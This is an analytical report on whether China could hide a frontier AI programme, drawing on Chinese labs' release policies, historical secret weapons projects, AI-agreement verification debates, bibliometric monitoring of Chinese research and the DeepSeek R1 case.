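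China kept its early nuclear and satellite programmes highly secret, and under Mao's "Third Front" policy it built hidden industrial cities in the remote west. Zhang expects its leaders to be tempted by the same methods if they think AI will shape national power as nuclear weapons did. The comparison is weaker on the commercial side, because private Chinese companies already sell AI around the world and none were selling nuclear weapons when the state chose to hide them. Zhang herself sees staffing as a problem, so her scenario has the state absorb part of Z.ai, which would be easier than building a secret laboratory from nothing.

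Jordan and Lily think the state is wary of taking over AI laboratories. Jordan argues that Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that he cannot rely on the state for the breakthroughs needed at the frontier. Lily adds that private companies have already produced very good models without the state. These are strong objections to nationalising a laboratory, but weaker ones to taking one finished model from a company and otherwise leaving the company alone.

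The staged release also shows how a model could stay hidden for months without anyone choosing secrecy, if officials afraid of blame kept postponing the decision to release it. To an outsider, a model delayed in evaluation would look the same as one the state had decided to keep to itself.

### What has happened since July

China's leading companies went on publishing strong models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July with no visible intervention, which made Aqib more confident in the open scenario. 周 reports that GLM-5.3, also released openly, scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, beating Anthropic's Mythos 5. This one result does not show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos 5 overall, and finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack. Still, the open release of GLM-5.3 suggests that Beijing is not determined to withhold every model with strong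 cyber skills.

The government was meanwhile preparing ways to intervene. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) explains that companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology and would be barred from exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data". DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had already registered and been cleared to release models openly and license them abroad.

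ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even where it restricts the transfer of the model itself. Foreign testers could still measure what such a model can do. But the registration system would let officials stop a particular set of weights from leaving the country, which would be useful in both the staged and the withheld scenarios.

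Companies have begun to set limits of their own. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy sorts models into three levels, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. An L1 model is weaker in the relevant risk area than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety tests. An L2 model matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the frontier, and needs approval from an internal ethics committee. An L3 model is at or beyond the frontier, and DeepSeek will publish its weights only if tests show a sufficient safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release.

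DeepSeek could therefore soon have a frontier model and not publish it, for reasons it has already explained. Models can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In late November, Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was late because of tighter American limits on overseas data centres and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). An analyst who treated every delay as a sign of state secrecy would raise many false alarms.

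MiniMax has come closest to ChinaTalk's fiction. Its new flagship M4 broke modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before, and in tests it chained software flaws together to attack the company's own systems. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of M4 and will offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. MiniMax announced this itself, and nothing in Ma's report suggests that the government ordered it. But foreigners who test the public version will not learn everything the institutions' version can do.

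## The case that a programme could stay hidden

States have kept very large weapons programmes secret. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, yet Germany surrendered without knowing how close the Americans were to a bomb, and Japan learned of the bomb only when it was dropped on Hiroshima. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while it developed weapons from plague, anthrax and smallpox. But outsiders found Iran's and Syria's secret nuclear sites before any of them had started running.

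| Programme | Size | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | About 125,000 workers at the peak; $2 billion | Three years from Germany and Japan, much less from the Soviet Union | Spies inside the project told Moscow; President Truman told everyone else in August 1945 |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | Some 30,000 staff at dozens of sites | About 15 years | Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 |
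| Natanz, Iran | Underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | About two years | An Iranian exile group named the site in August 2002 |
| Fordow, Iran | Tunnels for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain | About three years | Western intelligence services; American, British and French leaders announced it in September 2009 |
| Al Kibar, Syria | One reactor in a disguised building | About six years | Israel obtained photographs from inside, and bombed the reactor in September 2007 |

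Size made less difference to secrecy than one might expect. Biopreparat, with dozens of sites, stayed hidden more than twice as long as Syria's single reactor building. In most of these cases the decisive evidence came from people with inside access. American analysts had noticed the Syrian building in satellite images before they knew it held a reactor. Similarly, anyone can now see the huge military complex being built south-west of Beijing without knowing what it will contain. If Chinese laboratories are as hard to infiltrate as Arnold thinks, outsiders will be short of the inside evidence that was usually decisive in the past.

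The table also makes detection look easier than it is, because it can only include programmes that came to light.

Some of what protected the older programmes would also protect an AI programme. Most workers at the Manhattan Project's uranium plants did not know what they were making, and the builders and electricians at a Chinese data centre would not need to know which model ran there. Biopreparat had to make real medicines to explain its buildings, but a data centre needs less of a cover story because the same equipment can serve weapons research or online shopping. An AI programme would also need fewer people to keep the secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of experts able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture at hundreds to thousands. However, such a small group is easier for outsiders to watch, and a Soviet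 physicist inferred the American bomb project partly from a sudden lack of papers on fission.

Nuclear plants also leave evidence of their purpose. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium, but a data centre leaves no comparable residue. On the other hand, the Manhattan Project had wartime censorship and no satellites overhead, and it had to stay secret for only three years. A uranium plant can also use the same centrifuges for many years, while a hidden data centre falls behind the frontier unless it keeps receiving new chips, and each delivery could be noticed.

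### Iraq and the opposite mistake

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had been much larger than American intelligence had suspected. Analysts learned to expect concealment. In October 2002 the American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and five months later the United States and its allies invaded. Investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

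Much of the case against Iraq rested on its attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes and on the claims of an informant code-named Curveball. The CIA took the tubes for centrifuge parts, but they were meant for artillery rockets. Curveball described mobile germ laboratories that did not exist. AI chips are far more ambiguous than aluminium tubes, because nearly all buyers have an ordinary commercial use for them. Human sources were very valuable against Biopreparat, but they can also lie.

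American analysts also took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding. If a lack of evidence is just as likely with a programme as without one, then under Bayes' rule it should not change an analyst's belief that a programme exists. Anyone who argues that China could hide a programme perfectly therefore cannot count the lack of evidence for or against one, and has to base the suspicion on something else, such as motive.

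### Cheating on an agreement

Over decades of talks, arms control negotiators have rarely been able to rule out hidden programmes. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Moscow feared that the inspectors would spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

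*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the same treaty as a precedent for starting with what inspectors can check. Under one version of its draft AI agreement, states would have ten days to declare and centralise every data centre with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents, and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. This would give intelligence services time to prepare for the harder search, but the paper acknowledges that it would also give states time to hide chips and set up secret sites.

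Daley adds that an inspection record detailed enough to show that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also reveal trade secrets or military weaknesses. Better analytical tools make this worse, because they extract more sensitive information from the same record. If China refused to admit inspectors, that would therefore be weak evidence of a secret programme, since an honest government might also refuse.

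Baker and colleagues reason that a verification system catches violations about as often as its weakest part does, because a rational cheat will target that part. Suppose inspectors had an 80 per cent chance of catching a state that built a hidden data centre, 60 per cent if it lied about the work done in a declared one, and 20 per cent if it rented chips abroad through a front company. The state would rent the chips, so the inspectors would have only a 20 per cent chance of catching it.

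This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which five weak signals gave an 83 per cent chance of detection. Those signals all came from the same project, so each gave outsiders another chance to find it. Extra ways of watching one route don't help if the state takes another that nobody is watching. Baker and colleagues allow for practical obstacles, and renting half a million chips abroad without attracting attention would be a considerable one.

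### Half a million hidden chips

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the best-known attempt to put numbers on a hidden Chinese project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down together and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors present this plan, called "Plan A", as a recommendation rather than a prediction, but they do try to predict how China would cheat.

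The estimate mentioned earlier, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without clear proof, comes from this work. It is an 80 per cent interval, so the authors see one chance in five that the true figure lies outside it. It also assumes that China prepares competently and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, which gives these amounts:

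| Hidden compute | Share of the world total | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| The project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Middle estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |

That quarter of one per cent is 500,000 H100e, about three times what a 90-day training run for Grok 4 would have needed. If the chips were all H100s, they would draw about 500 megawatts, based on the power figures in Koopmanschap and Barten. In the scenario, the project is under a hydroelectric dam, which would supply water for cooling and electricity without using the public grid.

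China has already obtained chips on this scale in violation of American rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these. The trade was publicly known, but if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled compute left no public evidence. None of this shows that anyone has gathered the chips in one place, or that the state controls them.

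### Why it would be slow

In the scenario, a state with 500,000 hidden H100e is still very unlikely to win. One reader worked out that the hidden project reaches superintelligence in about 2044. An open race would have reached it in 2031, about a year after the agreement pauses progress. The reader asked why the project needs more than ten years to do one year of work. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little. About half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario go to AI research and development, 200 times what the hidden project has.

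The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* agenda for further research estimates that with a tenth of the compute, the final sprint to superintelligence would take six times as long, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower, or 12 to 64 times slower using the ends of the interval. The scenario's project progresses faster than the middle of that range implies, presumably because it can copy methods that others publish. The range is wide enough to include both a project that succeeds in twelve years and one too slow ever to matter.

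A slow project has to stay hidden for longer. Suppose outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year. The chance that they have found it is 27 per cent after three years, about as long as the Manhattan Project lasted, and 77 per cent after 14 years. With a 5 per cent chance each year, the figures are 14 and 51 per cent. This calculation treats the years as independent, which they are not really, since a project that has stayed hidden for five years is probably well hidden. Biopreparat stayed hidden for about 15. Still, anything that slows a secret project down makes it more likely that somebody will talk.

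The AI Futures Project thinks outsiders would very likely find a project of this size, but says it is less sure of that than of its wider claim about 2040. By then, in its scenario, lie detectors and new methods of checking what computers are doing have made everyone confident that no hidden project exists. Neither technology is ready today. The middle estimate of 1.5 million H100e is for what China could collect, and does not account for the chance that somebody later finds the chips.

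The team acknowledges that its analysis is uncertain and says more work could improve it a lot. Many members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says more simply that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that the other 1.5 per cent would take over a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The 1.5 per cent is close to the top of the team's interval, so Alexander is describing something near the worst case.

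### What critics reply

Some critics think the scenario makes hiding look too easy. One reader put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent, at least if the great powers had dismantled the factories that make advanced chips. The same reader believed that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a 14-year project would need nearly three sets of chips, and would have to obtain the later ones while foreign auditors watched the factories. I think this is the most serious gap in the case for a long-lived secret project, although a state could stretch its supply by hiding spare chips at the start.

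The reader also doubted that either government would try, because any government willing to sign such a deal would be afraid of AI. Another participant answered that each side could still gain by building something slightly more powerful than the agreement allowed. The history of Biopreparat supports the second view, because the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the ban on such weapons.

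Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* challenges the assumption of competent policy. Plan A needs declarations and monitoring equipment for about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, and many of the systems this requires do not exist. Friedman notes that Plan A's own authors give the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years, and that their individual estimates of the chance that Plan A happens range from 3 to 15 per cent. The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for how much China could hide therefore assumes a monitoring system that has not been built.

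Without that system, the limits are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, several times the top of the AI Futures Project's range. It is only a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster, and the missing chips probably belong mostly to many small owners. Even so, counting chips from public records cannot rule out a project of the size in the scenario.

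A different objection is that the hidden part of a programme might not need to be large. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that under the plan the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the agreement holds back progress in software. By 2033 a secret stock of 500,000 H100e would be a tiny fraction of the total, but if the deal broke down, all the declared chips could be used to speed up an uncontrolled race. One reader of the scenario argued that a state could therefore cheat by building a better AI in secret, then moving it onto a few per cent of the large data centres that everyone already knew about.

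This version of the hidden programme applies to China today, with no agreement needed. A small team could develop a method in secret on a few thousand chips, and the state could then order Alibaba or another large company to hand over a data centre. Outsiders would have seen the building, the chips and the power lines for years without learning about the plan. But methods that work on a small cluster often fail on a large one, so the team would have to test its method at scale before relying on it. For that it would need more chips or help from people outside the secret.

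### How better algorithms shrink the evidence

A discovery that reduces the compute needed to train a model weakens several signs of an AI programme at once, even if the state does nothing to hide them. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the programme needs a tenth of the chips, roughly a tenth of the electricity and a much smaller building. It also has fewer suppliers to pay and fewer people to keep quiet.

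The table below shows how a programme's initial requirement of 100,000 H100e would fall if algorithms improved threefold or tenfold a year. Both rates are illustrative.

| Years later | Threefold improvement a year | Tenfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| 1 | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 100 |

At the slower rate, the programme shrinks to 10,000 H100e in a little over two years, and at the faster rate in one year. Detection gets much harder below that size. A site with 100 H100e fits in a shipping container. Better chips also make the programme easier to hide, because they pack the same compute into less space. Splitting the work between distant sites might hide it further, although the largest decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation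 Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that how long today's detection methods stay useful depends on the real pace of these trends, which is hard to determine. The AI Futures Project is unsure how fast software is improving even now, and attributes most of the uncertainty in its slowdown rule to this. An estimate of how many chips a dangerous programme needs could therefore go out of date within a year or two.

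A Chinese team could benefit from an American company's better methods only by stealing them, working them out from published hints or discovering something similar. The AI Futures Project worries most about methods that spread. It argues that algorithms, unlike compute, leak to covert projects, so it wants an agreement under which progress comes mainly from adding chips. One critic replied that researchers might still discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case controls on giant data centres would achieve little. Another reader thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress only helps at large scale.

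How much this matters depends on the danger. If a model needs some fixed level of skill to help with a biological weapon, every improvement in algorithms reduces the computing power needed to reach that level, and a hidden team eventually reaches it with hardware that nobody would notice. If the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, the hidden team gains much less, because its rivals can use the same published methods on hundreds of times more chips. A small secret project could take the lead only by finding a method that its rivals lacked and keeping it to itself.

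Alexander accepts that no agreement can work forever, because once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and inspectors could not find them all. Governments that wanted to delay that point would have to restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that such limits are working, some aimed at covert projects. Research is harder to watch than hardware, since a new training method can begin with a few people and a small experiment.

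## What open publications have revealed about Chinese AI

China ranks first for both the number of AI papers it publishes and how often other researchers cite them, according to Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), a report on Stanford University's annual AI Index. Outsiders therefore have a huge number of papers to read, very few of which concern anything secret. To find the few that matter, analysts use bibliometrics, the counting and mapping of publications, authors and citations.

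### How analysts read a country's research

The method is easiest to follow in the 2023 study of Chinese "cognitive AI" by CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Chinese scientists had said that they were working towards general AI, and the team wanted to know whether their published research matched the claim. It went about this in roughly seven steps:

1. The team split general AI into a dozen topics, such as memory, reasoning and brain-inspired chips, and wrote search terms for each in Chinese and English. They checked that Chinese researchers really used the translated phrases.
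2. They ran the terms through Chinese and international databases and collected about 500 documents from 2018 to 2022.
3. An expert assessed the papers. The expert's approval was worth two points, and a paper earned one more for each of four other things: a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. Three points made a paper "interesting", and about a third of them qualified.
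4. They searched for other work by the authors of the interesting papers, then searched by funding code, by conference and on the websites of research institutes.
5. They matched different spellings of the same person or institution.
6. They counted which institutions and authors appeared most often and who worked with whom.
7. They compared the results with an older sample to see what had changed.

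Keyword and author searches produced 506 papers after the team removed irrelevant ones. Later searches raised the total to 850, so an analyst who had stopped after the first searches would have missed 40 per cent of the papers.

Authors were hard to identify in English-language journals. A name in Chinese characters usually identifies one person, but these journals print it in the Latin alphabet, where many different characters are spelled the same way, and often shorten the given name to an initial. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, can become "Zhu, S." The team could not match 30 per cent of first authors in English-language outlets to their Chinese names. The problem is worst for little-known authors, and a secret programme might well prefer to hire people unknown outside China.

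In 2018, China's main science foundation created nine funding categories for brain-inspired AI, each with its own code, according to Hannas and Chang in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*. F060707, for example, is for chips that imitate neurons. An analyst who knows the codes can see which subjects the state has chosen to fund, even when a paper's title is vague.

### What the Georgetown studies found

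CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards general AI were genuine. Chinese scientists were publishing on all twelve topics, and another 61 papers were about general AI but not any particular part of it. The 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors. At most 122 of the papers named a foreign institution, so foreigners were helping with the research but not leading it.

The team also compared what organisations said with what they published. An earlier study had identified 20 organisations that had publicly declared an interest in general AI. Seventeen of them appeared in the new sample, with an average of 25.2 papers each, against 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. This difference supports the organisations' claims, but less strongly than it appears to, because the team had searched for papers by scientists it already knew from earlier research, which partly explains the higher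 average.

According to the study, five Beijing institutions accounted for 70 per cent of the papers. That figure is probably too high, because it adds up the five institutions' separate totals (153, 152, 139, 104 and 39), which counts a paper twice if two of them worked on it together, as they often do. The study's averages imply that Chinese institutions were credited on papers about 1,440 times in all, counting each institution on a paper separately. The Beijing five had 587 of those credits, or 41 per cent, and Beijing is still far ahead of anywhere else.

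The team excluded thousands of papers on routine applications, including drones, face recognition, military uses and the prediction of people's behaviour, because the technology was old. That made sense in a study of general AI, but a search for *dangerous* AI would need to include many of those papers, because old technology can still be used to guide a weapon or find a dissident.

The Georgetown researchers also paid close attention to brain-inspired AI. For their earlier article, Hannas and Chang examined 561 papers and classed 352 as brain-inspired AI or closely related work. They found 30 institutes devoted to the field and cited a survey in which 74 per cent of Chinese AI scientists expected brain-inspired research to lead to general AI. However, the models that have since brought China close to the frontier are large language models, which learn mostly by predicting text. The 2023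 study included some papers on these models but said they were not a specific focus. Publications can accurately show which approaches scientists find promising without showing which ones will succeed.

### A watchboard and its first two tests

A single study goes out of date quickly. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) proposed a "watchboard" that would monitor Chinese AI continuously and alert analysts to changes. Software would search a database of Chinese institutes, large collections of academic papers, and the news and web for 100 to 200 terms, including the names of selected scientists. Regular surveys of AI experts would help decide which terms mattered most. The team admitted that, unlike analysts of weapons of mass destruction, it had no established list of warning signs, because nobody agrees on what general AI is and nobody has built it.

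The team tried out an early version on two places, and called one a success and the other a failure.

The watchboard's success was Xiamen University, on China's south-east coast. The university ran a project to build an "artificial brain" from 2008 to 2011, but a 2017 survey of the world's general AI projects dropped it. In 2021 Hannas and colleagues found a new AI institute there, professors who talked about general AI, and 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent. They also wrote that they had not found a "hot" research programme. An analyst could probably find similar signs at many large Chinese universities, so it is hard to tell whether this was an important rediscovery or a false alarm.

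A team of researchers who had followed Chinese AI for years overlooked AI work in Wuhan. They were surprised when a ranking they compiled in 2021 put a school at Wuhan University second in China for the number of AI papers in 2020, and first in 2015. In 2020 they had counted 118 grants, worth $13.7 million altogether, that China's national science foundation made for AI and brain research in 2018 and 2019. They left two more grants to scientists at another Wuhan university, worth $13 million together, out of their totals because the grants were unusually large. The team then missed the opening of a big AI computing centre in the city in May 2021.

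The university had published the papers, and the grants were on a public website. But the signs were less clear than they look in hindsight, because the school with all the papers is best known for library and information science, and the grants were for mapping the brain. The common practice of removing outliers had also hidden the most interesting data. A secret programme is likely to be an outlier too, so a watchboard should send extreme values to a person instead of deleting them.

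*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) is the Georgetown team's study of the city they had missed. It describes Wuhan as an alternative springboard to general AI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which the team published that December, reports a nationwide push to put AI into robots, drones and vehicles, which many in China regard as a path to general AI. The centre's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also runs Scout, which collects Chinese-language news and commentary on technology and sends e-mail alerts. Scout does part of the watchboard's job, but it covers news and policy more than research papers. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), one of its regular selections, pointed readers to a translated government plan for using AI agents in factories.

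### What military researchers put in print

Chinese military researchers publish on subjects one might expect them to keep secret. In November 2026, Chris Buckley of The New York Times reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies of AI and nuclear weapons. China relies on having enough missiles left after a first strike to hit back. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researchers fear AI will help American forces find, track and destroy those missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing estimated that the United States could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

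Chinese military institutes have also published doubts about China's own use of AI. In an account of Buckley's review, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) describes a study in which two such institutes warned against relying on AI too hastily. They argued that in a crisis, algorithms could amplify false data and lead commanders into disastrous decisions.

These studies are much better evidence of what worries Chinese officers than of what China has built. Researchers can write about American forces from American sources without revealing Chinese secrets, and they may exaggerate the threat to win funding for their field. Fear of falling behind could also lead a state to start a secret programme, so the studies slightly strengthen the case that China has a motive, but they don't show that such a programme exists.

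Older publications show that some Chinese fears about threats to nuclear forces predate the current AI boom. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, cites a Chinese defence scholar who wrote in 2018 that precise conventional weapons could threaten a country's nuclear forces. *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (Yuan, 2026) draws on journals such as *Strategic Decision Research* and *Military Digest*, which early this year carried an article on how generative AI could "empower" future warfare. Analysts can compare such articles over time to roughly date a change in military thinking.

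Reading many texts together can reveal priorities that no single author states. A 2018 analysis, described by the Jamestown Foundation, covered 904 technical Chinese writings on AI and found that their authors worried mainly about false negatives, where a warning system misses a real attack. American military analysts did not share this emphasis. A small item can be just as useful. In a November 2025 publication, China's National Defense University praised a research director in the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, for removing security measures that slowed command and control. This was presumably meant as a compliment, but it revealed a trade-off between speed and safety to foreign analysts.

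Outsiders can learn more from papers about working systems. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Many describe using distillation to build small, specialised models. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military software, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Other military researchers shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then navigate and help choose targets after losing its radio link.

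Outsiders can learn a unit's name, method and purpose from these papers. Purpose is normally the easiest thing to hide, as the first section explained, but these researchers published it themselves, probably because the work was ordinary enough for their superiors to allow it. The published papers don't show how many others the censors stopped.

The same papers also show how old published information can be. Unit 96941's 2025 paper used GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. The researchers may have done the work two years before publishing it, or they may still have been using an old model in 2025. The choice of model alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right, and the two have quite different implications for how advanced the unit is today.

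Researchers may also overstate how well their systems work. In 2024 the Jamestown Foundation found papers on ChatBIT, a military model that Chinese researchers had adapted from Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025) reports that ChatBIT seemed to do well in demonstrations of intelligence analysis and beat comparable models. Demonstrations by a model's own developers are weak evidence of how it would perform in a war, but the papers are much better evidence that the project existed and that its developers had started from an American model.

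### Did DeepSeek give any warning?

DeepSeek provides a rare test of what open publications can reveal, because it surprised people and left a public record. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that R1 had transformed the world's AI landscape "overnight".

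The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, published three weeks after R1, argues that observers might have anticipated R1. It cites official recognition, closeness to leading research institutions, and a network of related companies with proven technical skill. The table combines the article's main examples with DeepSeek's own technical publications.

| Date | What an observer could have seen | How much it set DeepSeek apart |
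|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2023 | The science ministry named an affiliate of DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, a "high-tech enterprise" | Very little; 13,191 companies in the same province had this label in 2023 |
| By 2021 | High-Flyer had put more than 1 billion yuan ($137 million) into two computing clusters | A lot, for a hedge fund |
| 2023 | DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of 30 main drafters of a data security standard | Somewhat, but the standard was not about building models |
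| February 2024 | DeepSeek published a cheaper way to train models to reason | A lot, to specialists |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek published V2, a model that was unusually cheap to run | A lot |
| September 2024 | Job advertisements in Beijing offered "top" computing clusters | Somewhat |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek let the public try an early version of R1 | A lot |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek published V3, with a detailed technical paper | Enough to show that it was close to the frontier |

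The official labels were almost useless as a warning. Even on the generous assumption that ten of the 13,191 labelled companies in Zhejiang province were going to build a leading AI model, an analyst would have had to investigate about 1,300 companies to find each one. The drafting role is also hard to interpret. The article dates the standards plan to March 2023 but says that the Beijing company began in May, so either someone added DeepSeek to the list later or one of the dates is wrong. An analyst can't call the role an early sign without knowing when it became visible.

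The technical papers were far more informative. DeepSeek's February 2024 paper, *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a training method called group relative policy optimisation. A model answers the same question many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that score above the group's average. Older methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how good each answer was, so dropping it saved a lot of memory and compute. DeepSeek later used the same method to train R1. Anyone reading the paper could have learned, almost a year before R1's release, that the company was working on reasoning and had an efficient way to improve it.

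The clearest warning was V3, which DeepSeek released with its paper on 26 December 2024, 25 days before R1 and a month before the market reacted. The paper reported that the company had trained V3 on just over 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips for less than $6 million. R1 was the same underlying model with further training in reasoning. Someone who knew about both V3 and the November preview could reasonably have expected a strong reasoning model from DeepSeek within months.

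Some people noticed DeepSeek. In November 2024, ChinaTalk published a translated interview with the company's founder and called DeepSeek a quiet giant leading China's AI race. DeepSeek wrote its main technical papers in English and anyone could read them for free, so language doesn't explain why so many others missed it.

A more likely explanation is that the papers contradicted what people already believed. According to Hannas and colleagues (2025), observers had thought that the United States held an uncontested lead in generative models. Anyone who believed that American export controls had crippled Chinese laboratories could easily have dismissed a small company's claims about its own costs. Professional observers of Chinese research had also mostly been watching large companies and state institutes. The 2023 Georgetown study covered a period before DeepSeek existed, but its list of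 leading institutions contained only universities and research institutes. Monitoring based on that list would probably have missed DeepSeek.

The cost figure then misled people in the opposite direction. Many readers took $6 million as the price of building the whole system, although DeepSeek's paper explained that it covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The Jamestown Foundation cites industry estimates that the company had spent closer to $1.6 billion on servers. The two figures could both be right, since they measure different things, but only the larger one is much use for judging the size of the programme.

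The foundation was therefore right that early indicators existed, though it gave too much weight to the official labels and too little to the papers. It also looked back from a known success. A fair test would require listing the indicators in advance, applying them to every Chinese AI company and counting how many matching companies achieved nothing remarkable. The article predicts that the next such surprise will come from a company with a similar network of useful connections. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 caused a stir in July 2026, fits this description, with a founder from Tsinghua University and money from Alibaba. But most of its Chinese competitors would fit too, so the prediction is hard to get wrong.

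DeepSeek also wanted to attract engineers and earn the respect of other researchers, so it published its methods. The most informative signs in the table are ones it chose to release. If Beijing had ordered the company to stop publishing at the start of 2024, analysts might have noticed the silence, but they would not have had the papers on reasoning, V2 and V3. The remaining evidence would have been some job advertisements, a label shared with 13,000 other companies, and a hedge fund's purchase of more chips than it seemed to need for trading shares.

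## What it would mean if publications stopped

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, wrote to Stalin to warn him about an atomic bomb. Two years earlier Flerov had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. When he found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals, he concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He was right, as a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* notes. Flerov wanted Stalin to restart Soviet nuclear research, which had stopped after the German invasion, and warned that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

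The letter probably mattered less than its fame suggests. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet spies had also told Moscow much more, and earlier. In September 1941, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995), an agent in London gave Moscow its first confirmation that Britain had decided to build a bomb. A month later Moscow received a British scientific report that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for one.

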